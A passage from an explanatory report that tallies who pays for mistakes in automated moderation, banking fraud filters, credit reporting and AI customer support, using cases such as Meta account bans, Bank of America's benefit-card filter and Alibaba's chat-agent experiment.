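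The review rule gives a rough idea of whether checking these removals would be worthwhile. The figures imply about 490 million removals in the quarter, of which about 53 million were wrong. If a reviewer on $15 an hour spent 30 seconds on each removal, checking them all would cost about $61 million. If the reviewers corrected 80 percent of the mistakes, each correction would cost $1.45. Reviewers had already checked some of these removals, so a second look might correct fewer mistakes. If it corrected only 20 percent, each correction would cost about $5.80. Many deleted posts are worth less than that to anyone, so a company could reasonably decline to check them all.

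Accounts are worth far more. Suppose that reviewing a ban takes 20 minutes of a $30-an-hour employee's time, or $10, and that a wrongful ban costs the user $600, as it did the locked-out trader in the earlier example. Review then saves money overall if more than about 2 percent of bans are wrong. If the platform bears 5 percent of the loss, review saves the platform money only if more than 42 percent of bans are wrong.

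Nobody could review every ban, however. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) counts 1.5 billion fake accounts disabled in one quarter, most presumably created by software shortly before. Human review makes more sense for the much smaller group of accounts that have some years of ordinary use and whose owners ask for it.

### Who paid for wrongful bans

Nobody outside the platforms knows how many established accounts they close by mistake. Meta's accuracy figures cover content rather than account bans. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions, asked platforms in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) to publish meaningful information on account bans. It received more than 750 eligible public comments on that case. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation although they had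 never posted anything of the kind. Others said strangers had taken over their accounts and broken the rules. People with a grievance are the most likely to write in, so these comments show what kinds of mistakes users report but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business on Instagram, with nearly a million followers, until Meta flagged it for fraud in March 2026. A week later Meta rejected her appeal and told her she could not appeal again. Constantin (2026) summarises the New York Times report on her case in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. A trader like this loses the list of followers as well as the profit on missed sales, and has to find the customers again.

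Artists who lose their accounts lose an archive as well as an audience. PRAZZLE Arts, a platform and magazine run from Hamburg, lost its Instagram page, and its founder Ann Austin told Ströbele Romero that the work of thousands of artists went with it. Festivals began to ask whether the organisation was stable, and some stopped replying. Austin paid for two subscriptions just to reach a person at Meta. She reached someone once, but that person couldn't help. Another artist, Emma Shapiro, has started legal action over her deleted account, according to *Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account* (Dawson, 2026).

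Some people lost accounts even though the software had flagged nothing they had done. Fran Soza Martínez, a Nicaraguan journalist in Berlin, found that Meta had blocked the Instagram pages of his podcast and of a service that lends equipment to queer and trans artists, because both were linked to a Facebook account that Meta had closed. When he followed the appeal link, he saw a message that Meta was examining his documents, although he had not sent any.

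Most people who are wrongly banned lose a way to reach others. Jasmine Ault, the Toronto marketing worker, had been on Facebook for 20 years. She told The Canadian Press' *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (2026) that she could not let her contacts know she had not blocked them. Her friends also lost a way to reach her, and they are even less likely than she is to be counted among those harmed.

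In its defence, Meta told the Times that its older tools, not the new AI, had banned all five accounts the newspaper had asked about. That matters when judging the new models, but it doesn't change who bears the loss.

The ledger below covers one of the Times cases, that of Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Hackers seized her accounts, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent identity documents, wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, and complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. None of this worked until the Times intervened.

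| Rodney's wrongful ban | Size | Who paid first | Who paid in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lost use of the group's accounts | Unknown | Rodney and the group | The same |
| Time spent trying to recover them | Unknown | Rodney | Rodney |
| False accusation of a serious crime | Unknown | Rodney | Rodney |
| Followers cut off from the group | Unknown | Followers | Followers |
| Handling her complaint | Unknown, probably small | The FTC | Taxpayers |
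| Investigating and raising the case | Unknown | The New York Times | The New York Times |
| Checking and restoring the accounts | Unknown, probably small | Meta | Meta |

The table doesn't give the size of each loss, but it shows that the party that made the mistake bore only the one in the last row. A newspaper escalated the case, which it can do for only a handful of people.

### Who paid for missed abuse

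In the Oversight Board's case, an automated system and a reporting process both missed a threat. In 2025 an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta acted only after she complained to employees she knew. After their first escalation, Meta removed a different post, which insulted her. Reviewers found the threats and closed the account only after a second escalation. People were involved both times, so the case also shows that human reviewers can look at the wrong thing. The Board observed that a user without her connections would have had no recourse.

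She told the Board that the account's followers had sent her many threats across several platforms, and that the security measures she took had restricted her work and private life.

| Threats against the journalist | Size | Who paid first | Who paid in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security measures and restricted work | Unknown | The journalist | The journalist |
| Fear and psychological harm | Unknown, she called it severe | The journalist | The journalist |
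| Time spent getting Meta to act | Unknown | The journalist | The journalist |
| Her report to the police | Unknown | Police | Taxpayers |
| Reporting that the public never got | Unknown | Her readers | Her readers |
| Two escalated reviews and the Board's case | Unknown | Meta | Meta |

The fifth row is speculative in her case, but the effect does occur among women journalists. In a survey the Board cites, 30 percent said online attacks had led them to censor themselves.

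Victims of missed abuse find it even harder than banned users to make a platform pay. A banned user at least receives a notice, whereas someone whose abuse appears in a picture may never learn that it is online and has no decision to appeal. The platform can also profit from a missed case. Kanchwala's *No System Perfect, Our Review Process May Not Detect All Policy Violations* recounts a BBC investigation, which reported that Instagram had shown a test account in India paid advertisements linked to child sexual abuse material. Meta removed the content the BBC had flagged and called the BBC's characterisation "categorically inaccurate". If the advertisers paid for those views, Meta made money from the advertisements until somebody noticed them.

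A single failure can also lead to both missed abuse and a wrongful ban. In May 2026, according to Constantin, hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts. The owner of a stolen account is harmed first by the theft the platform missed, and again if the thief breaks the rules and the account is banned.

### Courts, prosecutors and police

Public bodies end up doing some of this work, as the 41 American attorneys general complained to Meta in 2024. Brazil's courts took on much more of it in October 2026, during a presidential election. President Lula's campaign accused Meta of restricting his posts, and Meta blamed technical errors. The electoral court ordered the company to treat both candidates equally or pay about $98,000 a day. According to Wallace, Meta's reply listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction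 on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Federal prosecutors opened an inquiry and then sued.

So Meta can provide fast human review when the consequences of not doing so are serious enough. The campaigns got it under threat of a daily fine, while Austin waited months and lost. An automated system suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement, on a day of national demonstrations. The account was restored in about 90 minutes, although administrators could not access it for several more hours.

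Police bear a less visible burden. American law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed police officers, platform staff and NCMEC employees for a 2024 study. Officers said they received more reports than they could investigate. They said many lacked enough information to identify a suspect, and some were about viral images that people had shared as a joke or in outrage. The officers had trouble telling from the reports which ones involved a child in danger.

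A report can also be unusable because nobody at the platform looked at the file. The US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant before searching private material. Without a warrant, they may repeat a search that a private company has already made, but may not go further. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four of Wilson's email attachments to the digital fingerprints of known abuse images. No Google employee opened the files, but an investigator did, without a warrant. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering the western states, held that the investigator's search was unconstitutional because it went further than Google's. The Second Circuit took the same view in *United States v. Maher* (2024), but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

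Other federal appeals courts disagree. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth in *United States v. Miller* (2020) reasoned that a match with a known image is so reliable that opening the file tells police almost nothing new. That reasoning seems weaker when AI flags a new picture, because no person has seen it. NCMEC cannot solve the problem by opening the file before police do, because the Tenth Circuit held in *United States v. Ackerman* (2016) that NCMEC acts as part of the government.

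Police therefore have more work to do when no platform employee has opened the file. Suppose that looking costs the platform 25 cents, and that a warrant takes an officer three hours at $50 an hour. Each time police pursue an unopened file, the platform has saved 25 cents and the public has spent $150, while any child involved waits longer. Skipping the review also spares a platform employee from seeing the image, but in the cases that police pursue, an officer still has to see it.

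### Europe's attempt to move the cost back

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) tries to shift more of the burden of moderation mistakes onto platforms. Article 17 requires a platform to give a "clear and specific" reason when it removes content or suspends an account. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform for free, and requires the platform to decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Small companies are exempt from Article 20.

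Under Article 21, a user who is still unhappy can go to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays all the body's fees and refunds the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user does not have to cover the platform's costs unless the complaint was made in obvious bad faith, so the platform tends to pay either way. However, the body's decisions are not binding, so the platform can keep a user banned even after the user wins.

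In September 2025 Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Dublin, reported that it had received nearly 10,000 disputes since opening in late 2024 and had decided more than 1,500, over three-quarters of them against the platform. Those decisions include defaults, in which the platform did not hand over the disputed content and the body found for the user without being able to judge the post. At least in those cases, the platform chose to lose the dispute rather than take part in it. Because the figure includes defaults, and because only some users appeal, it doesn't show how often platforms are wrong.

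Dispute bodies decide very few cases compared with Meta's 53 million wrongful removals worldwide in one quarter, and their fees are too small to change platforms' behaviour much. Suppose a body charges the platform €100 a case and one wrongly banned user in 50 uses it. The platform then pays an average of €2 in fees per wrongful ban. Suppose also that 5 percent of bans are wrong, and that checking a ban costs €10 and corrects 80 percent of errors. Checking would save the platform money only if each wrongful ban cost it more than €250, which would require a fee of more than €12,500 a case. The fee goes to the dispute body, so a trader who wins gets her account back if the platform complies, but no compensation for the sales she missed.

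The direct duties in Articles 17 and 20 could do more, because regulators can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking them. For Meta, which reported $201 billion in revenue for 2025, the maximum would be about $12 billion. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not let users explain themselves or submit evidence. Meta told netzpolitik.org that it gives reasons as the DSA requires, but users Ströbele Romero interviewed had received only a vague reference to a broken rule.

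The DSA bans purely automated appeals, but a platform complies if a person supervises, and the user cannot see whether that person read the file or approved a screenful of the software's answers. The fines do not solve this problem. Soza Martínez and Austin both live under the DSA and had the right to a decision that software did not make alone, but neither could tell whether they had received one.

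## Credit and banking: who paid for refusals, frozen accounts and wrong files

Financial companies automate three decisions that can seriously harm people. A lender refuses an application, a bank freezes an account or denies a refund because it suspects fraud, and a credit bureau keeps a disputed entry in the file that lenders consult. People usually find out quickly that their account is frozen, often at a checkout, but they may not learn of a wrong entry in their file until a lender turns them down. When a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, neither side may ever know it was a mistake, because without a loan there is no repayment record.

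### Refusing a loan

Lending offers some of the best experimental evidence that software can outperform the people it replaces. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) used a randomised experiment on car loans to compare fully automated underwriting with human underwriters, who decide whether to lend and on what terms. The software's loans earned 10.2 percent more profit and defaulted 6.8 percent less often, so if 100 of every 1,000 loans approved by people defaulted, about 93 of every 1,000 approved by the software would default.

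People and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. On riskier, more complicated loans, people did much worse, while the software's results stayed fairly steady. The gap was also wider near cut-offs where an underwriter's interests could conflict with the lender's. An underwriter who wants to close a deal might nudge an application just over a limit. Indarte (2021), a finance scholar who discussed the paper at a conference, summarised this as people doing worst where the gains from manipulation were highest.

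In an earlier version of the paper, which covered 140,000 randomly assigned applications, Jansen and colleagues (2020) reported that the software's loans also carried higher interest rates. Some of the lender's extra profit may have come from charging borrowers more, rather than from better judgement of risk.

A second experiment found that some human discretion can help. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies credit scores to a large group of lenders, who use them for monthly credit decisions. Half the lenders, chosen at random, got a slider that let them adjust the machine's score. Sutherland (2021) reports in *Technology is changing lending* that lenders' departures from the recommended credit line were followed by larger falls in late payment and bigger sales orders. Because the lenders chose when to use the slider, the benefit of any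 particular adjustment is less certain than the benefit of having the option.

Two more recent studies help reconcile these results. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examined small-business loans on which officers made the final decision after seeing an AI recommendation. The officers added more profit when decisions drew on soft information, meaning facts that do not fit neatly into a form, and less when their interests conflicted with the lender's. In a field experiment described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's advice. So discretion seems to help when the officer knows something the model doesn't and has no reason to bend the rules. Car-loan underwriters may have known little that the model didn't and had some temptation to bend the rules.

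All these profit and default figures come from loans that lenders made. The two randomised experiments on cars and credit lines did not measure how many refused applicants would have repaid, or test human review of refusals. European court rulings on credit scores have made such review a current legal issue.

A lender can refuse too many people even when its model is accurate. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default costs it $6,000. The lender loses money on average when the risk of default exceeds about 14 percent, so it refuses everyone above that. Suppose also that a refused applicant who would have repaid loses $1,500 by paying more elsewhere, and that a borrower who defaults loses $2,000 through repossession. When these losses are included, a loan is worthwhile on average up to a risk of about 24 percent. Applicants with a risk between 14 and 24 percent therefore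 bear the cost of a policy that makes sense for the lender. Better software would sort applicants more precisely, but the lender would still refuse those above 14 percent.

A lender can find wrongful refusals directly through the random audit described earlier, by lending to a random sample of people the model would reject. If 1,000 of them had an average default risk of 20 percent, the lender would lose $1.2 million on defaults and earn $800,000 on the rest, for a net loss of $400,000. The audit would be a poor investment for the lender because the losses it would reveal fall mostly on other people.

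### Bank of America's fraud filter

Frozen accounts are much better documented. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 American states onto prepaid debit cards, and thieves stole from many of the cards. Federal law gives a bank ten business days to investigate a customer's report of an unauthorised withdrawal, or up to 45 days in most cases if it credits the money in the meantime. The bank has to prove that the customer authorised the withdrawal.

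Until September 2020, an investigation could include comparing the place of the withdrawal with the customer's home and usual habits, looking at cash machine footage, and contacting the customer. Reports of theft then surged. On 28 September the bank began running every report through an automated filter with three indicators. If a report met any of them, the bank skipped those steps, recorded that no error had occurred and, for most of the next six months, froze the account. These findings come from the *Consent Order* (2022) of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American regulator for consumer finance. A consent order is a settlement in which the company need not admit the findings.

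The most important indicator was crude. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Class Plaintiffs' Motion for Class Certification* (2025), the filter denied any dispute over a cash machine withdrawal, because such withdrawals require a PIN. The cards had only a magnetic stripe, which criminals can copy, even though the bank had been putting more secure chips on its ordinary debit cards since 2014. American Banker's *BofA seeks to dismiss COVID-era unemployment fraud claims* reports the bank's reply that its contract with California did not require chips.

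The bank knew that the filter would make mistakes. In an internal presentation that September, it acknowledged that deciding who was a fraudster would require a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". According to the CFPB, the filter wrongly denied roughly 188,000 reports. The order does not give the number of false reports that the filter correctly denied, so the filter's error rate is unknown.

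The bank also ran the filter over old cases and reversed more than 11,000 refunds that it had already investigated and declared permanent. One of these was a $1,000 refund to Kuang Ting Chong. When the bank took the money back in October 2020, his balance fell below zero, and his next benefit payments went towards the debt.

A freeze cut people off from the money in their accounts and stopped new benefits from arriving for weeks, sometimes months. The CFPB found that some customers paid late fees and interest, missed phone and utility bills, or faced eviction, foreclosure or car repossession.

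### Sending the work to the state

To unfreeze an account, Californians generally had to prove their identity to the state's unemployment agency, the Employment Development Department (EDD), rather than to the bank. In July 2020 EDD had about 1,400 staff and received an average of 6.7 million calls a week. In August it answered and resolved 1 percent of its calls. The bank was in contact with EDD every week that summer but did not tell it about the filter or the freezes.

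The bank's customers could not report a theft online or at a branch, and between September and December 2020 they waited more than an hour on average to reach the claims department by phone. J. Michael Willrich, a cardholder in San Diego, lost about $5,000 in transactions, some of them in Washington state, more than 1,200 miles away. He spent about an hour on the phone going through the transactions, and the bank mailed its denial one business day later. He says an employee later told him that baseless denials were a known problem and that no person had looked at his claim.

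Until March 2021 the bank also made exceptions for customers in particular hardship whose complaints reached its executives through an elected representative, a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press. It repaid Lindsay McClure and Roland Oosthuizen the day after they sued in January 2021, and Candace Koole and Azuri Moon within about a week of a joint legal complaint that April. McClure's refund went into an account that was still frozen, so she could not spend it for another two weeks.

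In March 2021 the bank changed freezes into blocks, which customers could lift by proving their identity to the bank. It stopped using the filter in June 2021, after a federal judge barred its use. The judge also required the bank to reopen denied claims and to set up phone lines staffed around the clock.

### What the bank can say, and what it paid

Bank of America cites an estimate by California's auditor of nearly $10.4 billion in fraudulent benefit claims as of January 2021. The bank explained to ABC7 News that some impostors who had obtained benefits spent the money and then reported their own spending as theft to be paid again. It also admitted that it had denied many legitimate cardholders. The CFPB's press release, *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million*, also describes criminals filing false claims, whom the bank would have rewarded by paying everyone.

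Investigating claims cost the bank more than denying them. Suppose 100 people each report a theft of $1,800, half of them honestly, and each investigation costs $80. Investigating every claim accurately costs the bank $98,000, of which $90,000 is refunds it owes. If it denies everyone and only one honest customer in five persists and gets paid, it spends about $18,800. Denying everyone saves the bank about $79,200, nearly all of it money that belongs to customers.

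In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, fined it $125 million. Together the fines came to about $1,200 for each wrongly denied report. The orders also required the bank to refund wrongly denied claims, pay a lump sum for the harm caused by losing access to the account, and let an independent administrator consider larger losses. The CFPB expected these payments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars. It barred the bank from claiming a tax deduction or insurance reimbursement for the $100 million fine.

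In the example, being caught would cost the bank $72,000 in overdue refunds and $60,000 in fines. A manager who thought the chance of being caught was below about 60 percent would therefore still have expected the filter to save money. Compensation for delay would lower that threshold somewhat.

The final cost is still unknown. Remediation was still under way in October 2024, more than two years after the orders. In August 2026 a federal judge let more than 100,000 Californian cardholders take most of their claims to trial, including claims for triple and punitive damages, according to *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion* (2026) by Altshuler Berzon, the firm representing them. The bank maintains that it has fully repaid the cardholders, and in June 2026 it asked the court to break up the classes, arguing that they include fraudsters (Law360).

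### A ledger for one frozen account

Azuri Moon's card was declined at a restaurant in October 2020 because someone had withdrawn $1,800 from his account. He told the court in a declaration that he spent about 11 hours on the phone over three days before he could report the theft. The bank denied his claim five days later. He filed a police report and faxed it, as the bank had instructed, but a month later an employee told him the fax had not arrived. The bank then froze his account on 17 December. It repaid him 164 days after he reported the theft and restored his access to the account ten days later.

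The ledger uses a rate of $20 an hour for his time, as in the earlier example of a stopped benefit. The borrowing cost is calculated as if he had replaced all the missing money with a loan at 20 percent annual interest.

| Moon's frozen account | Size | Who paid first | Who paid in the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen money | $1,800 | Moon | Bank of America |
| Benefits he could not receive or use | About $5,100 over 17 weeks | Moon | Unknown how much he received later |
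| Borrowing to cover both gaps | About $330 if he borrowed it all | Moon | The bank, if its redress covered it |
| First 11 hours on the phone | $220 | Moon | Moon, unless he wins damages |
| Later calls, faxes and stress | Unknown | Moon | Moon, unless he wins damages |
| Police report | Unknown | Police | Taxpayers |
| Reopening his claim | Unknown, probably small | The bank | The bank |
| Lawsuit | Unknown | His lawyers, the bank and the court | Undecided |

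The thief caused the first loss, and the bank would have owed the $1,800 with or without a filter. The rows below it show the cost of removing human review, most of which fell on Moon. The table leaves out the fines because they went to the government. Moon had lawyers and probably kept better records than most cardholders.

### Cash App and other people's banks

Block, which owns the payment app Cash App, moved the work to other firms. It offered no live phone support until February 2021, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), although it printed a phone number on its cards. Callers heard a recording that sent them back to the app. Many searched online for another number and found fake ones posted by criminals, who talked them into giving up control of their accounts. People whose stolen identities had been used to open accounts were in an even worse position because they were not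 customers. To complain, they could send a letter, try social media or open a Cash App account themselves.

Block often sent template messages to customers who did get through in the app. In some, it said it could do nothing more and closed the case without addressing it. In others, it asked whether old problems were still unresolved, which cleared the queue and left customers to start again. Block also sometimes refused refunds solely because the payment came from a device that regularly used the account, a fixed rule that fails when a thief pays from a stolen phone.

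For most of 2017 to 2022, Block told customers who disputed a payment drawn from their bank account to ask the bank for a chargeback, a request to reverse a card payment. The bank then did the paperwork. From 2019 on, Block contested at least 75 percent of these requests without checking whether the customer had authorised the payment. If the bank submitted a request again, Block nearly always gave in.

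Block ended up not paying between 25 and 36 percent of the chargebacks it received. It therefore paid at least 64 of every 100, but it had accepted no more than 25 without disputing them, so banks must have submitted at least 39 twice. Whether the customer got the money depended mostly on whether the bank thought a second attempt was worth the effort. If resubmitting costs a bank $25 in staff time, it has little reason to do so over a $20 payment, however clear the theft. In Dukes and Zhu's model, a firm uses hassle to discourage its own customers, but Block's practice also discouraged banks.

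The CFPB's director said when announcing the order that Cash App had "burdened local banks with problems that the company caused". Block agreed to pay up to $120 million to customers and a $55 million penalty, without admitting the findings. The banks got nothing for their staff's time. The penalty equalled roughly five days of Cash App's 2023 gross profit, which was about $4 billion.

### How a dispute becomes a code

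A person who misses payments because their account is frozen may also end up with a bad credit file, and a file can become wrong when a lender or debt collector reports something false. In the United States, three credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, hold most of these files. The law lets people dispute an entry for free and generally gives the bureau 30 days to investigate.

The bureau usually passes the dispute to the lender or collector that supplied the entry, through a shared online system, e-OSCAR. The CFPB's 2012 study of the credit reporting system found that the bureaus settled only about 15 percent of disputed items themselves. Software or a clerk translates the person's letter into a short code, such as one meaning that the account belongs to someone else, sometimes with a line of text or an attached document. The lender or collector compares the name, address and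 balance with its own records and sends back a code to confirm, change or delete the entry. The bureau then updates the file or leaves it unchanged.

That comparison catches typing mistakes but misses errors in the supplier's own records, because the two copies will agree. If a collector has bought a debt attached to the wrong person, its records will list that person as the debtor, and any letter she has proving otherwise helps only if someone reads it. Rechecking the figures would not have exposed the error in Robodebt's averaged incomes either.

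Neither the credit bureau nor the lender has much money at stake when a file is wrong. Lenders pay the bureaus, and the people in the files can't take their files elsewhere. In January 2025 the CFPB fined Equifax $15 million over its handling of disputes, which included ignoring documents people had sent. Equifax was processing about 765,000 disputes a month, so the fine came to about $1.60 for each dispute in a single year, less than it would cost to pay someone to read the evidence for even five minutes.

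The most careful measurement of credit file errors is the Federal Trade Commission's 2012 study, in which 1,001 people reviewed their files with help and 26 percent found an error that could matter. After disputes, 21 percent had something in their file corrected, 13 percent saw their credit score change, and about 5 percent saw it improve enough that they might get a cheaper loan. In 2024, 44 percent of Consumer Reports volunteers reported a mistake and 27 percent a serious one. Volunteers may sign up because they already suspect a problem, and nobody checked their findings, so the 2012 study is a better basis for estimating costs. If its 5 percent still applied to 200 million files, about 10 million people would be at risk of paying too much to borrow.

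Some disputes end because people give up. In a 2015 follow-up, the FTC went back to 121 people from the study whose disputes had not been fully resolved. About 70 percent still thought their file was wrong, and half of those planned to drop the matter.

### Complaints at the regulator

Others take unresolved disputes to the CFPB, which forwards most complaints to the company concerned and publishes the totals. It received about 1.7 million complaints in 2023 and 3.2 million in 2024, when roughly 85 percent were about credit reports and similar files. The number kept rising in 2025, while the bureau's capacity to deal with complaints came into doubt. That April its new leadership tried to dismiss about 1,500 of its roughly 1,700 employees, which led to a court fight.

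The totals overstate the number of wronged people. Credit repair firms charge customers to dispute entries in bulk, including accurate ones that the firms hope lenders won't bother to defend, and AI tools can write a plausible complaint in seconds. Even if four in five of the 2024 complaints about credit files were mass-produced and had no merit, about 540,000 would remain.

However, a complaint written by AI can still be true. The software makes complaining easier, so some of the increase may come from people with real errors in their files who would once have given up. A bureau that rejects every complaint that uses a familiar template will reject theirs too. False complaints also take up staff time at the regulator and the lender, a burden caused by the complainant rather than by a bureau's mistake. Investigators cannot reliably tell true complaints from false ones by reading them. They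 would have to take a random sample and trace each disputed debt back to the original contract or payment record.

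## Customer support: who paid when the agent could not solve the problem

Most customer support failures are small. Someone gets a wrong answer about a refund, or no answer at all, and has to ask again. Few people go to a regulator over that, so there are fewer public records of these failures than of frozen bank accounts. But companies log every chat, and one company has run a large randomised experiment that assigned some chats to AI.

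### Alibaba's experiment

The Chinese company Alibaba ran its test in August 2024 on Taobao, its main shopping site, where about 38,000 remote workers answered customers by chat. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, published in May 2026, reports the results. Those described earlier, on questions the AI could not handle, were fairly reassuring, but the rest are less so.

Alibaba split 647 workers at random, by employee ID. For 17 days, 302 of them had an AI agent that took some of their chats, while the other 345 answered all their chats themselves. The researchers compared how each group's results changed from the previous two weeks, when nobody had the AI. The study covers 680,676 chats, of which Alibaba classed 39,432, or 5.8 percent, as standard enough for the AI. Alibaba labelled the control group's chats the same way, so the researchers could compare the AI's chats with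 similar ones that people had handled.

The AI identified what the customer wanted, asked follow-up questions and applied solutions from Alibaba's standard procedures. Every AI chat had a worker who could take over. Two monitoring programs alerted that worker, one when a request went beyond the AI's abilities and the other when the customer's wording suggested frustration or doubt. Because a worker was always available, the experiment can't show what happens when no one can take over from the software.

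With the AI, chats in the eligible group were 16.8 percent shorter, and customers who left a rating scored them 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back about the same issue within seven days rose by 2.3 percentage points, but this may be chance, since the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 0.6 points to a rise of 5.2. When the researchers redid the analysis by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. Repeat contacts followed 43 percent of all chats.

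Customers whose chats stayed with people got slightly better service than before. Workers with access to the AI switched away from these chats less often, finished them 1.8 percent faster and got ratings 0.091 points higher. Because these chats made up 94 percent of the total, the small gain offset the larger loss on the AI's chats, and the overall average rating did not change significantly. In effect, service got somewhat worse for customers with simple questions and slightly better for those with harder ones. The gain also depended on Alibaba keeping its workers at about three chats at once, so that they could use the time saved to pay more attention to each. A company that cut staff instead would probably lose the benefit.

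### How the AI's chats ended

The researchers then matched each of 11,069 chats started by the AI to a control-group chat with the same kind of problem, a similar first message, and a customer and worker with similar histories. The paper reports changes in duration as differences in logarithms, so its 40.8 percent increase for angry customers is an actual increase of about 50 percent. The table shows the converted percentages.

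| How the AI chat ended | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI finished it alone | 35% | −48% | −0.6 points | −0.86 |
| Software handed it over: beyond the AI's abilities | 44% | +21% | +0.4 points | −0.01 |
| Worker chose to take over | 12% | +10% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| Software handed it over: customer frustrated | 9% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |

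Unlike the technical handovers, the chats that software handed over because of frustration went badly on every measure. The software handed them over late, after the customer's irritation had built up, whereas workers who stepped in on their own judgement did so much earlier and had better results. These workers' customers came back less often than those in the control group, although that difference is only weakly significant.

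Workers also sent fewer messages after a late handover, an average of 8.9 compared with 10.0 after a technical handover. They sought less information and offered weaker solutions, though they expressed about as much sympathy. The researchers think workers saw these customers as lost causes. Pay may have contributed. Alibaba paid workers by the chat, and the paper describes a quality bonus only for chats that the AI could not take, so a long argument with an angry customer earned no more than a quick answer. Pay can't be the whole explanation, because the same terms applied to technical handovers, where workers put in more effort.

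These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because the chats that ended in anger were not randomly selected. The control chats paired with them started out similarly, but many never went wrong. Some of the 954 frustrated customers would have lost patience with a person too, so the 50 percent and the 6 points probably overstate the effect of the late handover.

The first row of the table is more surprising because its bias runs in the other direction. These chats had gone smoothly enough that nobody stepped in, yet customers rated them 0.86 points lower. Weighted by the number of chats, they account for about two-thirds of the total fall in ratings. These customers came back no more often than others, so the researchers attribute the lower ratings to the AI's manner. But some customers may have given up, which would look the same in the data as a solved problem.

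In one chat reproduced in the paper, a human worker caught an error that the AI had missed. A customer had paid 653 yuan for something she returned and received a refund of only 598. The AI correctly told her that the refund had gone through, but it also said there was no issue. The worker who took over found that the refund had left out a service fee, and paid it.

### Who lost the time

The paper's averages allow a rough ledger in minutes, on these assumptions:

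- A chat that a person handles from start to finish takes 7.7 minutes of the customer's time and 4.1 minutes of the worker's attention, over about seven exchanges. These are averages for all Taobao chats, and the AI's simpler ones may be shorter.
- After a handover, the worker spends the usual time on each remaining exchange, plus half a minute reading what came before.
- Chats that the AI finishes take none of the worker's time.
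- A repeat contact takes as long as a first one.

| Minutes per chat, compared with a person handling all of it | Customer | Worker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI finished it alone | −3.7 | −4.2 |
| Software handed it over: beyond the AI's abilities | +1.7 | −0.5 |
| Worker chose to take over | +0.5 | −0.7 |
| Software handed it over: customer frustrated | +4.3 | −0.5 |
| Average of all AI chats | −0.1 | −1.8 |

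Customers as a group saved about as much time as they lost, but only because the 35 percent whose problem the AI solved saved almost four minutes each. The other 65 percent lost an average of 1.8 minutes. The support side saved time in every row, even on the worst chats, because the customer had already spent several exchanges with the AI before a person joined.

At first those savings went to the workers, who earned the same fee for less effort. Alibaba gains once it pays less per chat or needs fewer workers. Failures cost Alibaba a fee for each repeat contact, which came to 60 extra fees per 1,000 chats with frustrated customers.

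The randomised comparison is more favourable to the AI. Taken at face value, it shows the AI saving each customer about 1.2 minutes on the first chat and adding 0.2 minutes in extra repeat contacts, a net saving of a minute. The weak point is the assumption that a repeat contact takes only 7.7 minutes. If finding the order again, waiting and explaining everything a second time took the customer 52 minutes, the saving would disappear. Neither calculation accounts for the lower ratings.

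### What has changed since 2024

Language models have improved a lot since August 2024. A current one would probably finish many of the chats that the AI had to hand over for technical reasons, which were the largest group. It might also be more pleasant to talk to. If so, the gain in speed and the share of satisfied customers should now be larger than Alibaba found.

Better models help less when the company has not given the AI the authority to do what the customer needs. They also don't change when the company's software brings in a person or how the company pays that person. The problems caused by late handovers could therefore persist, although a model that detects irritation sooner would reduce them. As the AI handles harder cases, the customers left for staff may also be more frustrated.

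The Alibaba researchers review other field experiments that also had mixed results. An AI voice system in a call centre reduced complaints in some cases, but when it misheard callers, more of them asked for a person. AI assistance in online chats made replies faster and improved customers' mood, but it did poorly when customers were complaining about an earlier failure.

### Klarna's two announcements

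Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, is the best-known example of a firm that replaced support staff with AI and then reversed the decision, though both parts of that account need some qualification.

Klarna (2024) announced in February that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time staff. The company reported that customers were as satisfied as with human agents, that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25 percent, and that customers finished in under 2 minutes instead of 11. It expected $40 million in extra profit that year.

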